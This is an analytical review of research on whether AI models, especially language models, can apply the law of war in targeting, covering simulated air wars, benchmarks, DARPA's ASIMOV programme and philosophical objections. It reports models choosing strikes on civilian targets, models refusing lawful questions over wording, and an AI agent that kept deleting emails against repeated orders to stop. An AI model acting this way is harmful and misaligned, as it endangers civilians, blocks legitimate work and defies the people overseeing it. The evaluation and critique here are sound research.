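A model can state a rule correctly and still break it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this in a simulated air war with six countries, each controlled by a copy of the same model. Drinkall withheld the countries' names so that the models would not imitate real states. Each run lasted 14 turns. On each turn, every copy received profiles of the other countries and a summary of recent events, wrote down its private reasoning, and chose up to three of 30 possible actions.

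Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The others included diplomatic messages and cyber operations. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each model had ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

A strike counted as civilian if the target was a commercial airport, refugee camp, religious gathering, hospital or residential city. The dual-use targets were bridges, telecommunications hubs, power facilities, ports and railway stations. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, based on three past strikes on that type of target. These numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

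| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

With 30 runs per model, some of these differences could be due to chance. LLaMA-3.1 was more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to strike a civilian target at least once, but the results do not reliably show whether those two differ from each other.

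Averaged over the three models, expected harm rose from 16.5 casualties per strike in the first four turns of a run to 27.7 in the last five, and civilian strikes became more frequent. Drinkall did not test why. The countries may have been retaliating, since each model received reports of earlier attacks before choosing its next action. Earlier research that Drinkall cites could also explain the rise, because it found that models become less consistent over long exchanges. Either explanation would be a reason not to rely on a short test to predict a model's behavior on a long mission.

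The menu named the targets, so the civilian strikes did not come from a failure to recognize them. Ignorance of the law is also unlikely to explain GPT-4o's strikes, given its score on Johns and colleagues' questions. All three models still avoided civilian targets most of the time. If every country used all its choices, a run contained 252 actions, and picking at random from the menu would have produced 42 civilian strikes on average.

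The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and a model may behave differently when it plays a hostile state in a game than when it advises a real commander. The study also did not compare the models with human players. The dual-use figures are even harder to interpret, because the law has no dual-use category and some of these strikes could have been lawful. The simulations are therefore better evidence that models can choose plainly unlawful targets than of how often they would do so in a war.

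### Newer models and realistic scenarios

The models in Drinkall's study are now old. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones in January and February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

The team wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries. Many scenarios involved human shields, cultural sites or military targets close to protected buildings. Each model had to write its own plan instead of choosing from a list of options. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models used these to score the plans by majority vote.

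Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the situations where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. The three large open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three small open models scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. All three models used as judges were also being tested, so the ranking at the top is less reliable than the gap between large and small models.

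Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19% and forbidden weapons 11%. Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints broke fewer of them, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice that a constraint applied. When five of the models reasoned at length before answering, their compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues call this a "highly effective" safeguard, which overstates the result, since Claude Opus 4.6 still broke the law in 5.5% of cases.

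The poor results of the small models matter because a drone cannot carry the hardware that larger models need. On a laptop with a powerful graphics chip, the small models took between 27 and 31 seconds per decision, far longer than the five-second limit Li and colleagues set for tactical use. Compressing them to a quarter of their size made them faster, but still too slow, and reduced their compliance to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Small models will improve, but in early 2026 a weapon would have needed a radio link to use one of the better models, and an enemy can jam that link.

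Li and colleagues also removed or falsified part of the information in each scenario. They scored the resulting plans on tactical quality, from 0 to 1, so the scores don't directly measure legal compliance. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the sentences were missing, and to 0.48 when false reports replaced the same share of the facts. The models rarely became more cautious. They tended to pick one of the conflicting reports and ignore the other, which is dangerous if one report describes the trucks ahead as a military convoy and the other as full of refugees.

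### Wording and explanations

A legal conclusion should depend on the facts and the law, but a model's answer can also depend on the wording of the question. Johns and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused some lawful questions, apparently because they contained terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent". In Drinkall's simulations, Gemini-2.5 chose 82% more strikes on dual-use targets when the scenario named the Middle East than when an otherwise identical scenario named the South China Sea. The region had no clear effect on strikes on civilian targets.

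Refusals are a poor sign of legal understanding. The commercial models in Li and colleagues' test refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied with the law less often when it did answer.

Engineers can reduce this problem by standardising the wording of the question, although they cannot standardise the intelligence reports that people write during a war. They can also ask the same question in several ways and hold fire unless every answer permits the attack. That would catch answers that change with the phrasing, but not a mistake that the model makes under every phrasing.

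Models can also explain their answers, unlike an image classifier that produces only a label and a score, but the explanation is more generated text and may not describe what caused the answer. Suppose a model permits an attack because a report calls someone a "militant", then explains that the person was carrying ammunition to a firing position. The explanation would be legally relevant and could be true, but the model might have permitted the attack even if the person had carried no ammunition.

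To check whether a model's decision to permit an attack depended on the presence of ammunition, testers can remove the ammunition from the description and leave everything else unchanged. If the model still permits the attack, the ammunition was not necessary to its decision. Drinkall saved the models' private reasoning for later study but analysed only their actions, so the published results do not show whether the stated reasons caused the strikes.

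A model's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its conclusion, because a military lawyer can compare it with the evidence and reject the strike if the evidence doesn't support it. This check works for a decision support system if the lawyer has enough time, but not for an autonomous weapon, because nobody reads the explanation until after the strike.

### From pictures to facts

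Tests so far have given the models the facts in words. A weapon would have to get many of those facts from its sensors, and models that read images can make mistakes before any legal reasoning begins.

Battlefield medicine offers a rough comparison. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tests five small and medium-sized open models on recognising medical procedures in video frames. The models identified between 67% and 85% correctly, and did worse when a procedure was only partly visible. Qwen2-VL-7B was the best at recognition but only 26% accurate on questions it should have declined to answer. InternVL3-38B recognised 74% of procedures and was 93% accurate on the questions it should have declined. Knowing when to abstain would probably matter more than recognition for a weapon that must hold fire in cases of doubt.

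When the researchers substituted frames from a different procedure, four of the models gave the original answer at most 14% of the time, as expected if they were using the frames. Phi-3.5-Vision still gave it 33% of the time, compared with 67% with the right frames. Some of its correct answers were therefore probably based on something other than the frames, and an explanation of those answers that cited the frames would have been misleading.

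Larger models also have trouble combining vision with rules. In *ARC* (2026), Google DeepMind tested whether models obey the physical safety limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use. When they had to consider those limits, physics and images together, all the models, including GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 (all from 2025), broke the constraints at least 30% of the time. Neither test involved telling civilians from combatants, but both give reason to doubt that a model that scores well on written legal questions would do as well when judging from a camera feed.

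### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DeepMind's robot test, ASIMOV-2.0, is unrelated to the ASIMOV programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA's programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon handles it. Its name stands for *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* (2024), the title of DARPA's January 2024 call for proposals. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a 24-month programme and compares its intended rating scale with technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate how mature an invention is.

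In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales, to develop tests and simulated scenarios. The programme does not build weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) names the University of New South Wales as a partner of Arizona State University.

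Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, and colleagues at Lockheed Martin and Penn State propose one approach in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They break the claim that a weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. A proposed use of the weapon scores 0 if it is illegal, 1 if it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher if it does better. Letters record additional merits, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm further than the law requires. The team plans to use Arkin's old scenario of the convoy, the hospital and the taxi, but the paper contains no test results.

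A group that includes Kitware has tested a similar method with DARPA funding. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) rates each condition of a test from 10 to 100 and takes the lowest rating as the difficulty of the whole test. In its example of spotting a vehicle from the air, the conditions are time of day, rain, fog and altitude. A search in the thickest fog would rate only 10 if it took place at noon. Using the lowest rating stops developers from claiming too much after one success, but it is a strange measure of difficulty. Rain and fog also make a scene hard to see rather than ethically hard.

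The final score can also rank a worse drone above a better one. In the team's worked example, a drone that passes every check scores 30, while one that fails the easiest check scores 50, because the calculation ignores failed checks. The failure appears only in a separate confidence figure, which falls from 100% to 67%.

Diller and colleagues ran a simulated drone through 215 set-ups that varied the number of civilians and their distance from the target. The drone classified bystanders and enemies well and usually completed its mission, but even in easy conditions it often marked targets for attack when bystanders were close, a fault that a test of recognition alone would have missed. The team concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present.

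Combining several ethical measures into one score requires weights, and the choice of weights can decide the result. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) demonstrate this with invented data in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They rate the use of a weapon in two scenarios, giving the first 15 points for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second 8 and 10. With weights of 0.54 for protection and 0.46 for proportionality, the first scenario scores higher, at 9.94 to 8.92. A method that accounts for an expert's expectations produces weights of 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scores higher, at 9.86 to 4.77. Somebody still has to decide how much the safety of soldiers counts against the safety of civilians, because calculation alone cannot settle which weights are right.

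### A model that describes and rules that veto

A model can state a rule correctly and still break it, so designers might enforce the most important rules outside the model. Saito and colleagues describe an incident from February 2026 in which a user told an AI agent to review an inbox and only suggest deletions. The agent lost that restriction when its software condensed the earlier instructions, and it began deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop. If the email program had blocked deletions, the emails would have been safe even after the restriction was lost.

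In a hybrid weapon, a language model would describe the scene and propose a strike, and a separate program like Arkin's governor would check the proposal against fixed prohibitions. The program could block a strike but not order one. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this design for AI agents, including autonomous weapons, in which software checks each action against machine-readable legal instruments tied to a responsible person. They list testing it in practice among the open questions.

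A veto works best when the model has detected a protected person or object and proposes the attack anyway. In Drinkall's simulations, a program that blocked five menu options would have prevented every strike that counted as an attack on a civilian target. Diller and colleagues' drone recognised bystanders well, so a rule against marking targets within a set distance of them would probably have prevented many of its mistakes.

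The veto depends on the model's description, including any mistakes in it, just as Arkin's governor depended on its evidence generator. Designers can avoid some of these errors by giving the veto separate data, such as a map of hospitals and the weapon's position. The veto could then block an attack on a hospital that the model had described as a barracks.

Li and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much this could achieve. Attacks on protected sites and the use of forbidden weapons, which fixed rules can describe fairly well, made up 38% of the violations. Most of the rest were disproportionate force or indiscriminate attacks on civilians, where a short list of prohibitions helps much less. These proportions are for all nine models combined and may differ for the best ones.

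A second model could also judge decisions against a checklist written by lawyers. Li and colleagues tested five models as judges on 27 decisions that human experts had already assessed. The models agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without them. The published percentages imply that 14 of the decisions were unlawful, and that the models missed about 16% of these with the checklists and 37% without. The sample is small, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that models can judge better with written rules than without them. A check that misses about one unlawful strike in six could not be the only safeguard. The models also judged written plans, so the result does not cover errors in perceiving the scene.

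A veto, like MinAI's list of protected objects, cannot provide evidence that a person is a lawful target. In a hybrid weapon, that evidence would still come largely from the model's description.

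## Comparing machines with human soldiers

Most tests so far compare a machine's answers with the correct ones. Ronald Arkin thinks it is more important to compare machines with soldiers, who also kill civilians, usually by mistake but sometimes on purpose. If soldiers make more errors than a machine, an army might save lives by using the machine even though it sometimes kills the wrong person.

### Arkin's argument, step by step

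Arkin made this case in 2010 and restated it a few years later in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers break the law of war, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by mistake.
2. Fear, anger, frustration and the desire for revenge cause some of these violations, and a machine has no such emotions.
3. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who someone is, even if the army loses the machine as a result.
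4. Machines could therefore come to break the law less often than soldiers do in similar situations.
5. Using such machines would then save civilians, and armies might even have a moral duty to use them.

Arkin also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe.

He thinks machines can eventually outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow situations. He also supported a moratorium until autonomous weapons meet international standards. Some critics accept part of this claim. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, although he still finds something wrong with it.

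A machine without fear or anger avoids some causes of error, but it may have others, such as mistaking a hoe for a rifle. The lack of these emotions therefore does not by itself make it better than a soldier. Gordon Johnson, a Pentagon official, told the New York Times that robots are not afraid and do not forget their orders. Sharkey quotes him and replies that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine.

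Arkin's point about holding fire is more convincing, but it favours unmanned weapons in general, because a soldier who controls a robot from a safe distance can also wait and risk losing the robot. Arkin adds that robots serving alongside soldiers could record violations and perhaps deter them, but an unarmed robot could do this too.

Machines without emotions would also not prevent violations that leaders order. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including genocidal thinking, the wish to punish a population, and the belief that killing civilians helps to win. AI systems need not have these motives, as he rightly says, but a government that does have them could choose a target profile to match, and the weapon would apply it without the reluctance that some soldiers would feel.

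Soldiers' reluctance to shoot may save more people than Arkin's argument allows for. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, in which only 15% said they had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned these figures. But if soldiers do often hesitate to shoot, a machine that recognised people as well as they do but never hesitated could kill more civilians.

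### What the 2006 survey measured

Arkin's main evidence that soldiers break the rules is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's Office, based on a survey of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
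| Would report a unit member for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Those who reported high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those who reported low levels.

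These answers are good evidence that many troops held attitudes at odds with their training, and that a substantial minority acted on them. They are much weaker evidence about unlawful killing, because the 10% figure combines assaults with damage to property and does not count deaths. Some people may also express extreme opinions without acting on them, and others may hide what they have done. The link with anger fits Arkin's argument, but heavy fighting could have caused both the anger and the mistreatment.

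None of the survey figures that Arkin quotes concerns honest mistakes of identification, so they do not provide a human error rate to compare with a classifier's. A study of Vietnam veterans that he cites has a similar limitation, because it groups men who had only seen atrocities with men who had taken part in killing noncombatants.

### How people misidentify targets

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls strong emotions, and that no such soldier exists. Three American attacks illustrate his point.

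- In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain suspected that the approaching aircraft was hostile and discounted signs that it was civilian.
- In 2015 US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians. They had assumed the building was a Taliban base and thought its arches confirmed this, although arches were common in the region.
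- In 2021 a US drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model in the same area, and the drone's operators overlooked evidence that did not fit.

Heller attributes all three to *confirmation bias*, which leads people to favour evidence for what they already believe. The drone operators in Kabul were not in personal danger, so removing the instinct for self-preservation would not have prevented their mistake.

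It is unclear whether a machine would have done better. A weapon programmed to attack cars of a certain make in a certain area would have attacked the same car. In a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, which Heller also uses, a commander destroys a white Jeep with a black roof because software indicates that enemy officials are probably using one. Most cars in the area match the description, and this one is carrying civilians. Heller presents the case as a human failure to consider base rates, but an autonomous weapon with "white Jeep, black roof" as its target profile would make the same error every time. Machines can also ignore contrary evidence, as Li and colleagues found with language models.

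Heller also draws on experiments. In one, anxious police officers shot nearly one in five suspects trying to surrender, almost twice the rate of calmer officers. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. People holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding guns. American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

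These results support Heller's claim that stress, fatigue and stereotypes impair human judgement. They do not show how often soldiers shoot the wrong person in war, because researchers choose difficult cases and may give participants only a brief glimpse of each one.

Armies could provide better figures, but their records have large gaps. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Even a complete list of mistaken shootings at a checkpoint would not be enough to calculate a false-positive rate, which also requires the number of harmless people the soldiers let through.

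### How much the law depends on reading minds

Critics often say that a machine cannot apply the principle of distinction because it cannot understand intentions. Heller replies that the law mostly depends on what people wear and do. An attacker only has to recognise a uniform to identify a regular soldier. A civilian who fires at troops is taking a direct part in hostilities whatever the motive, and even belligerent nexus does not depend on what the person was thinking.

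This is a good reply to the claim that a machine must read minds, but objective facts can also be hard to obtain. A machine can use a report about who is waiting in the truck without understanding the emotions of the thief at the military base, but somebody has to supply that report.

Heller also treats recognising surrender as a matter of identifying one of a limited number of internationally accepted behaviours, such as raising both hands. But the ICRC commentary he quotes gives these behaviours as examples and does not exclude unusual signals. Heller argues that feigned surrender often fools soldiers too, since otherwise the trick would have died out. He admits that there is no obvious way to compare how well people and machines detect it.

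Heller accepts that people sometimes have an advantage over machines. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller agrees that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that would clarify the situation, a person would be better able than a machine to recognise the children's behaviour as play.

Heller then changes the story so that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a friend killed. The children are fifteen, and there is noisy fighting all around. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake, which is plausible. But he worsens the conditions only for the soldier, although smoke and dust from the same fighting would interfere with the machine's camera.

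### Which human should be the standard

A machine is most likely to do better than a frightened recruit at close range, because fear, exhaustion and the need for self-defence make the recruit more likely to make mistakes. But an army could remove much of the danger to the recruit by providing a remotely controlled robot. An autonomous robot should then be compared with one that has a human operator.

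A trained crew watching from a distance is harder for a machine to outperform, because the crew may have hours to observe a building, ask for more intelligence and consult a lawyer. But Heller doubts that training and experience help much. In one experiment, experienced naval air-defence officers had the same biases as novice trainees. This is evidence against Sharkey's proposal to spend money on better ethical training, monitoring and accountability instead of on autonomous weapons. Heller adds that telling people about their biases rarely removes them, although holding people accountable can improve their decisions somewhat.

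However, armies can reduce the harm a bias causes without eliminating the bias. They can require longer observation, or have a second team look for evidence that the target is civilian. Heller acknowledges that changing the circumstances in which people decide can help, but says militaries do not choose those circumstances in combat. His argument is convincing for an ambush but much less so for a planned air strike, which commanders can often delay.

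Machines could also be compared with a person aided by software, whose performance depends on how the two divide the work. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses AI to detect people and vehicles in video from drones and other sources. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, it detected a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two agricultural labourers and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is correct, the software improved detection, but the commander misjudged the vehicle it found.

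Heller uses research on automation to argue that human supervision is unreliable in general. People tend to accept a machine's recommendations even when the machine is wrong, but they can also ignore correct information, as the Vincennes crew did when the ship's combat system showed that the airliner was climbing. They also struggle to stay alert when monitoring a screen for long periods. Heller concludes that people should make the important decisions when they program and activate a weapon, in the "cooler moments before combat begins".

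People probably think more clearly before a battle than during it, but they also know less about what will happen. A programmer working in advance cannot know that refugees will be using a particular road during the attack. The research is also better evidence against having people approve a machine's suggestions than against having a machine check people's decisions. Software that can block a human attack but never start one, such as Galliott and Scholz's MinAI, would let an army keep human judgement and still catch some human mistakes.

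An army deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon should therefore compare it with the best alternative for the same task, which may be a rested operator with blocking software, or no attack at all. Heller reads the legal duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians as requiring states to use autonomous weapons if these would minimise civilian casualties. By the same reasoning, a state would have to choose the operator with blocking software if that would reduce casualties further. The legal requirements do not drop when soldiers perform badly, so a weapon could outperform the average soldier and still be unlawful to use.

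### Errors that people would not make

Sharkey warns that a machine can fail "in a way that no human ever would". He gives the Israeli Harpy as an example of a weapon with limited powers of discrimination. This loitering munition searches for enemy radar signals and dives at their source, but it cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. A pilot would have at least some chance of noticing the school.

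An average error rate can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 20 of 10,000 civilians, with the errors spread evenly across the population, and a machine wrongly attacks 10. If all 10 are among 50 farmers who carry a particular tool, the machine has halved the number of victims but raised each farmer's risk from 0.2% to 20%.

Those ten fewer victims matter, and the concentration of errors does not make the machine worse overall. But an army that knew only the average error rate might send the weapon to a village full of these farmers. A commander who knew the rate for each group could keep it away until engineers had corrected the fault. Human errors can also fall mainly on one group, as the experiment with pictures of Middle Eastern men suggests, so researchers should report those by group too.

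Civilians may also find unusual errors harder to avoid. A civilian can try to reassure a nervous soldier by moving slowly and showing empty hands, but can do little about a weapon that reacts to the shape of a farm tool, especially if the army keeps the weapon's target profile secret.

### What a fair trial would need

Heller's figures for machines and people come from different tasks. One AI system sorted photographs of clothing and other consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, about as accurate as people. A company's weapon detector could recognise certain types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. Neither task involved deciding whether someone was a combatant, and the experiments with police officers and soldiers tested something different. Arkin's case rests on surveys, history and expected improvements in technology. Neither Heller nor Arkin cites a trial in which machines and people judged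 the same combatants and civilians, so their evidence cannot show which would distinguish them better.

A direct trial would give machines and people the same scenes, background information and time limit. The organisers would have to establish the true status of everyone in the scenes from independent evidence, not from an annotator's impression of the picture. The scenes would need to include armed farmers, wounded soldiers and people surrendering in unusual ways, as well as easy cases. The organisers should test tired soldiers under stress, rested crews and people aided by software, and expose the machines to dust, darkness and jamming.

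The machines and the soldiers would both need the option of holding fire. The organisers would have to count missed fighters as well as wrongly attacked civilians, because otherwise a machine that never fired would win. They should also test complete attacks, because an accurate classifier does not prevent flying errors like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

Such a trial would have to be large. If soldiers wrongly attacked 2% of civilians and the machine 1%, the organisers would need about 2,300 independent encounters with civilians for the soldiers and as many for the machine to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, they would need about 47,000 for each. They could run most of these in simulation, but soldiers who know that nobody can die may behave differently.

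### If strikes multiply

Even a weapon that outperforms human soldiers in a fair test could increase civilian deaths if an army uses it more often. If civilian deaths per strike halve but the number of strikes doubles, the total stays the same. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), Sharkey warned that automated weapons could extend the range of legally questionable targeted killings.

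Records from Somalia show how much the number of strikes matters to civilian deaths. The monitoring group Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes there in the two years before Project Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79 between the two periods.

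| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. To keep the total at 25, the military would have had to reduce deaths per strike by 58%.

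The figures do not show that AI caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which changed the conditions for strikes there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes in which Maven's algorithms helped remains classified. People still made the decisions to attack, so Maven's record is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. The Somali figures are evidence against any simple claim that AI had made strikes safer for civilians, though harm might have risen even more without it.

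More strikes could also save civilians if they replaced artillery bombardments or shortened a war. A useful comparison would therefore have to estimate how the whole campaign would have gone without the weapon. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they might make it easier for democracies to go to war. He thinks critics understate this risk, because a weapon that harms fewer civilians also removes a reason not to fight. He replies that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect. That is true, but the additional deaths are still relevant to whether autonomous weapons would save civilians.

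## Whether correct decisions would be enough

Suppose engineers solved every problem described so far and built a weapon that always sorts people as an ideal lawyer with full information would. It recognises every sincere surrender, holds fire when in doubt and never mistakes a hoe for a rifle. Some philosophers think it would still be wrong to let this weapon choose whom to kill.

This weapon might still kill civilians as collateral damage, but it would never target one by mistake. Most of the people with a complaint against it would therefore be combatants whom a soldier could also have killed lawfully. Philosophers call such complaints *deontological* objections, meaning that they count against an act even when it has the best results. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins require a deontological objection to hold even if autonomous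 weapons would achieve a just cause with the fewest casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and the army's own troops.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who made the argument from codifiability, have a second argument that would survive even if someone managed to write morality down as rules:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
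2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all.
3. So something is morally wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, however good its decisions are.

To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues imagine a racist soldier in a just war who attacks only lawful targets but fights because he hates the enemy's race. They expect most people to think that deploying him would be wrong. Their second case, which Madock (2024) also describes in *Robot warfare*, is a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by killing. They think that deploying an autonomous weapon is like deploying the sociopath.

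The second premise depends on what it takes to act for a reason. Purves and colleagues favour the view that it takes beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. A weapon's firing always has some explanation, such as a match with its target profile, but on this view the weapon does not regard the match as a justification. Anyone who thinks a future AI system could have beliefs will reject the premise for that system.

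A guided missile does not act for reasons either, but few people object to it on that ground, because the person who fires it has chosen the target. The argument therefore works only if an autonomous weapon makes a choice that a missile does not. Purves and colleagues accept the odd consequence that a mine that exploded only under lawful targets would be open to a serious objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the new mine would choose whom to kill. They add that its ability to spare civilians also counts in its favour.

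Bad motives are a bigger problem for the argument. A soldier who shoots an enemy rifleman out of hatred does not break the law of war if the rifleman is a lawful target. *Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) argues that Purves and colleagues confuse what makes a person good with what makes an act good. This is convincing because the hateful soldier's shot may stop the same attack as a dutiful soldier's. People may also object to the racist soldier because they expect him to mistreat prisoners later, even though in the example he obeys the rules. A machine has no hatred that could lead it to mistreat prisoners.

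Purves and Jenkins themselves, writing with Skerker, later acknowledged that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the argument would favour replacing them with machines.

Another reply appeals to the commander's reasons. Wood (2024) points out that, for nearly all autonomous weapons, some human is ultimately responsible for the decision to deploy them. If a commander launches a weapon to stop an invasion, the weapon may carry out that purpose as a missile would. But how far the commander's reason applies to a particular death depends on the instructions. An order to attack the tanks crossing a bridge tonight gives a reason for each strike, but an order to attack anyone the law allows does not, because the law may permit an attack on an army cook asleep in barracks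 even if no one has a reason to kill him. Even a weapon that distinguished combatants from civilians perfectly would therefore need a person to supply a military purpose. Arkin's governor had a version of this safeguard, since it allowed the weapon to fire only if an obligation applied and no prohibition did.

Purves and colleagues say their objection could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, and the imagined weapon makes none.

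### Respect for the person attacked

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow looks for the objection in the foundations of the principle of distinction. He starts from *War and Massacre*, a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the limits on warfare do not depend only on results. Even in war, Nagel thought, whatever people intentionally do to someone should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". Sparrow's argument then runs roughly as follows:

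1. The rules about whom an army may attack rest on respect for the humanity of everyone involved, including the enemy.
2. Attackers show this respect by acknowledging the features that make someone a lawful target, or that protect that person.
3. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody does this.
4. So autonomous targeting fails to show respect, even when it is accurate.

If this is right, the principle of distinction requires a relation between people as well as correct sorting, so a machine could put everyone in the correct category and still not satisfy the principle.

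The argument's third step treats the robot as the killer, but a robot may be only a tool. The relation would then be between the officer who launched it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. Sparrow acknowledges this weakness in the abstract of a preprint of *Robots and Respect*, where he says that the strongest version of the argument depends on seeing the robot itself as doing the killing. That is hard to maintain about software that is not a moral agent. Even *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a critical reply to Heller, credits Heller with a useful reminder not to anthropomorphise autonomous weapons.

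But as Sparrow notes, the more defenders of these weapons praise them for making complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to believe their claim that the weapons are mere tools that only transmit an officer's intention. This objection is weaker against a short written rule, such as "attack tanks inside this area", because the machine has little left to decide. It applies most strongly to a language model that weighs intelligence reports and reaches conclusions nobody predicted, even though that approach seems the most promising for hard cases.

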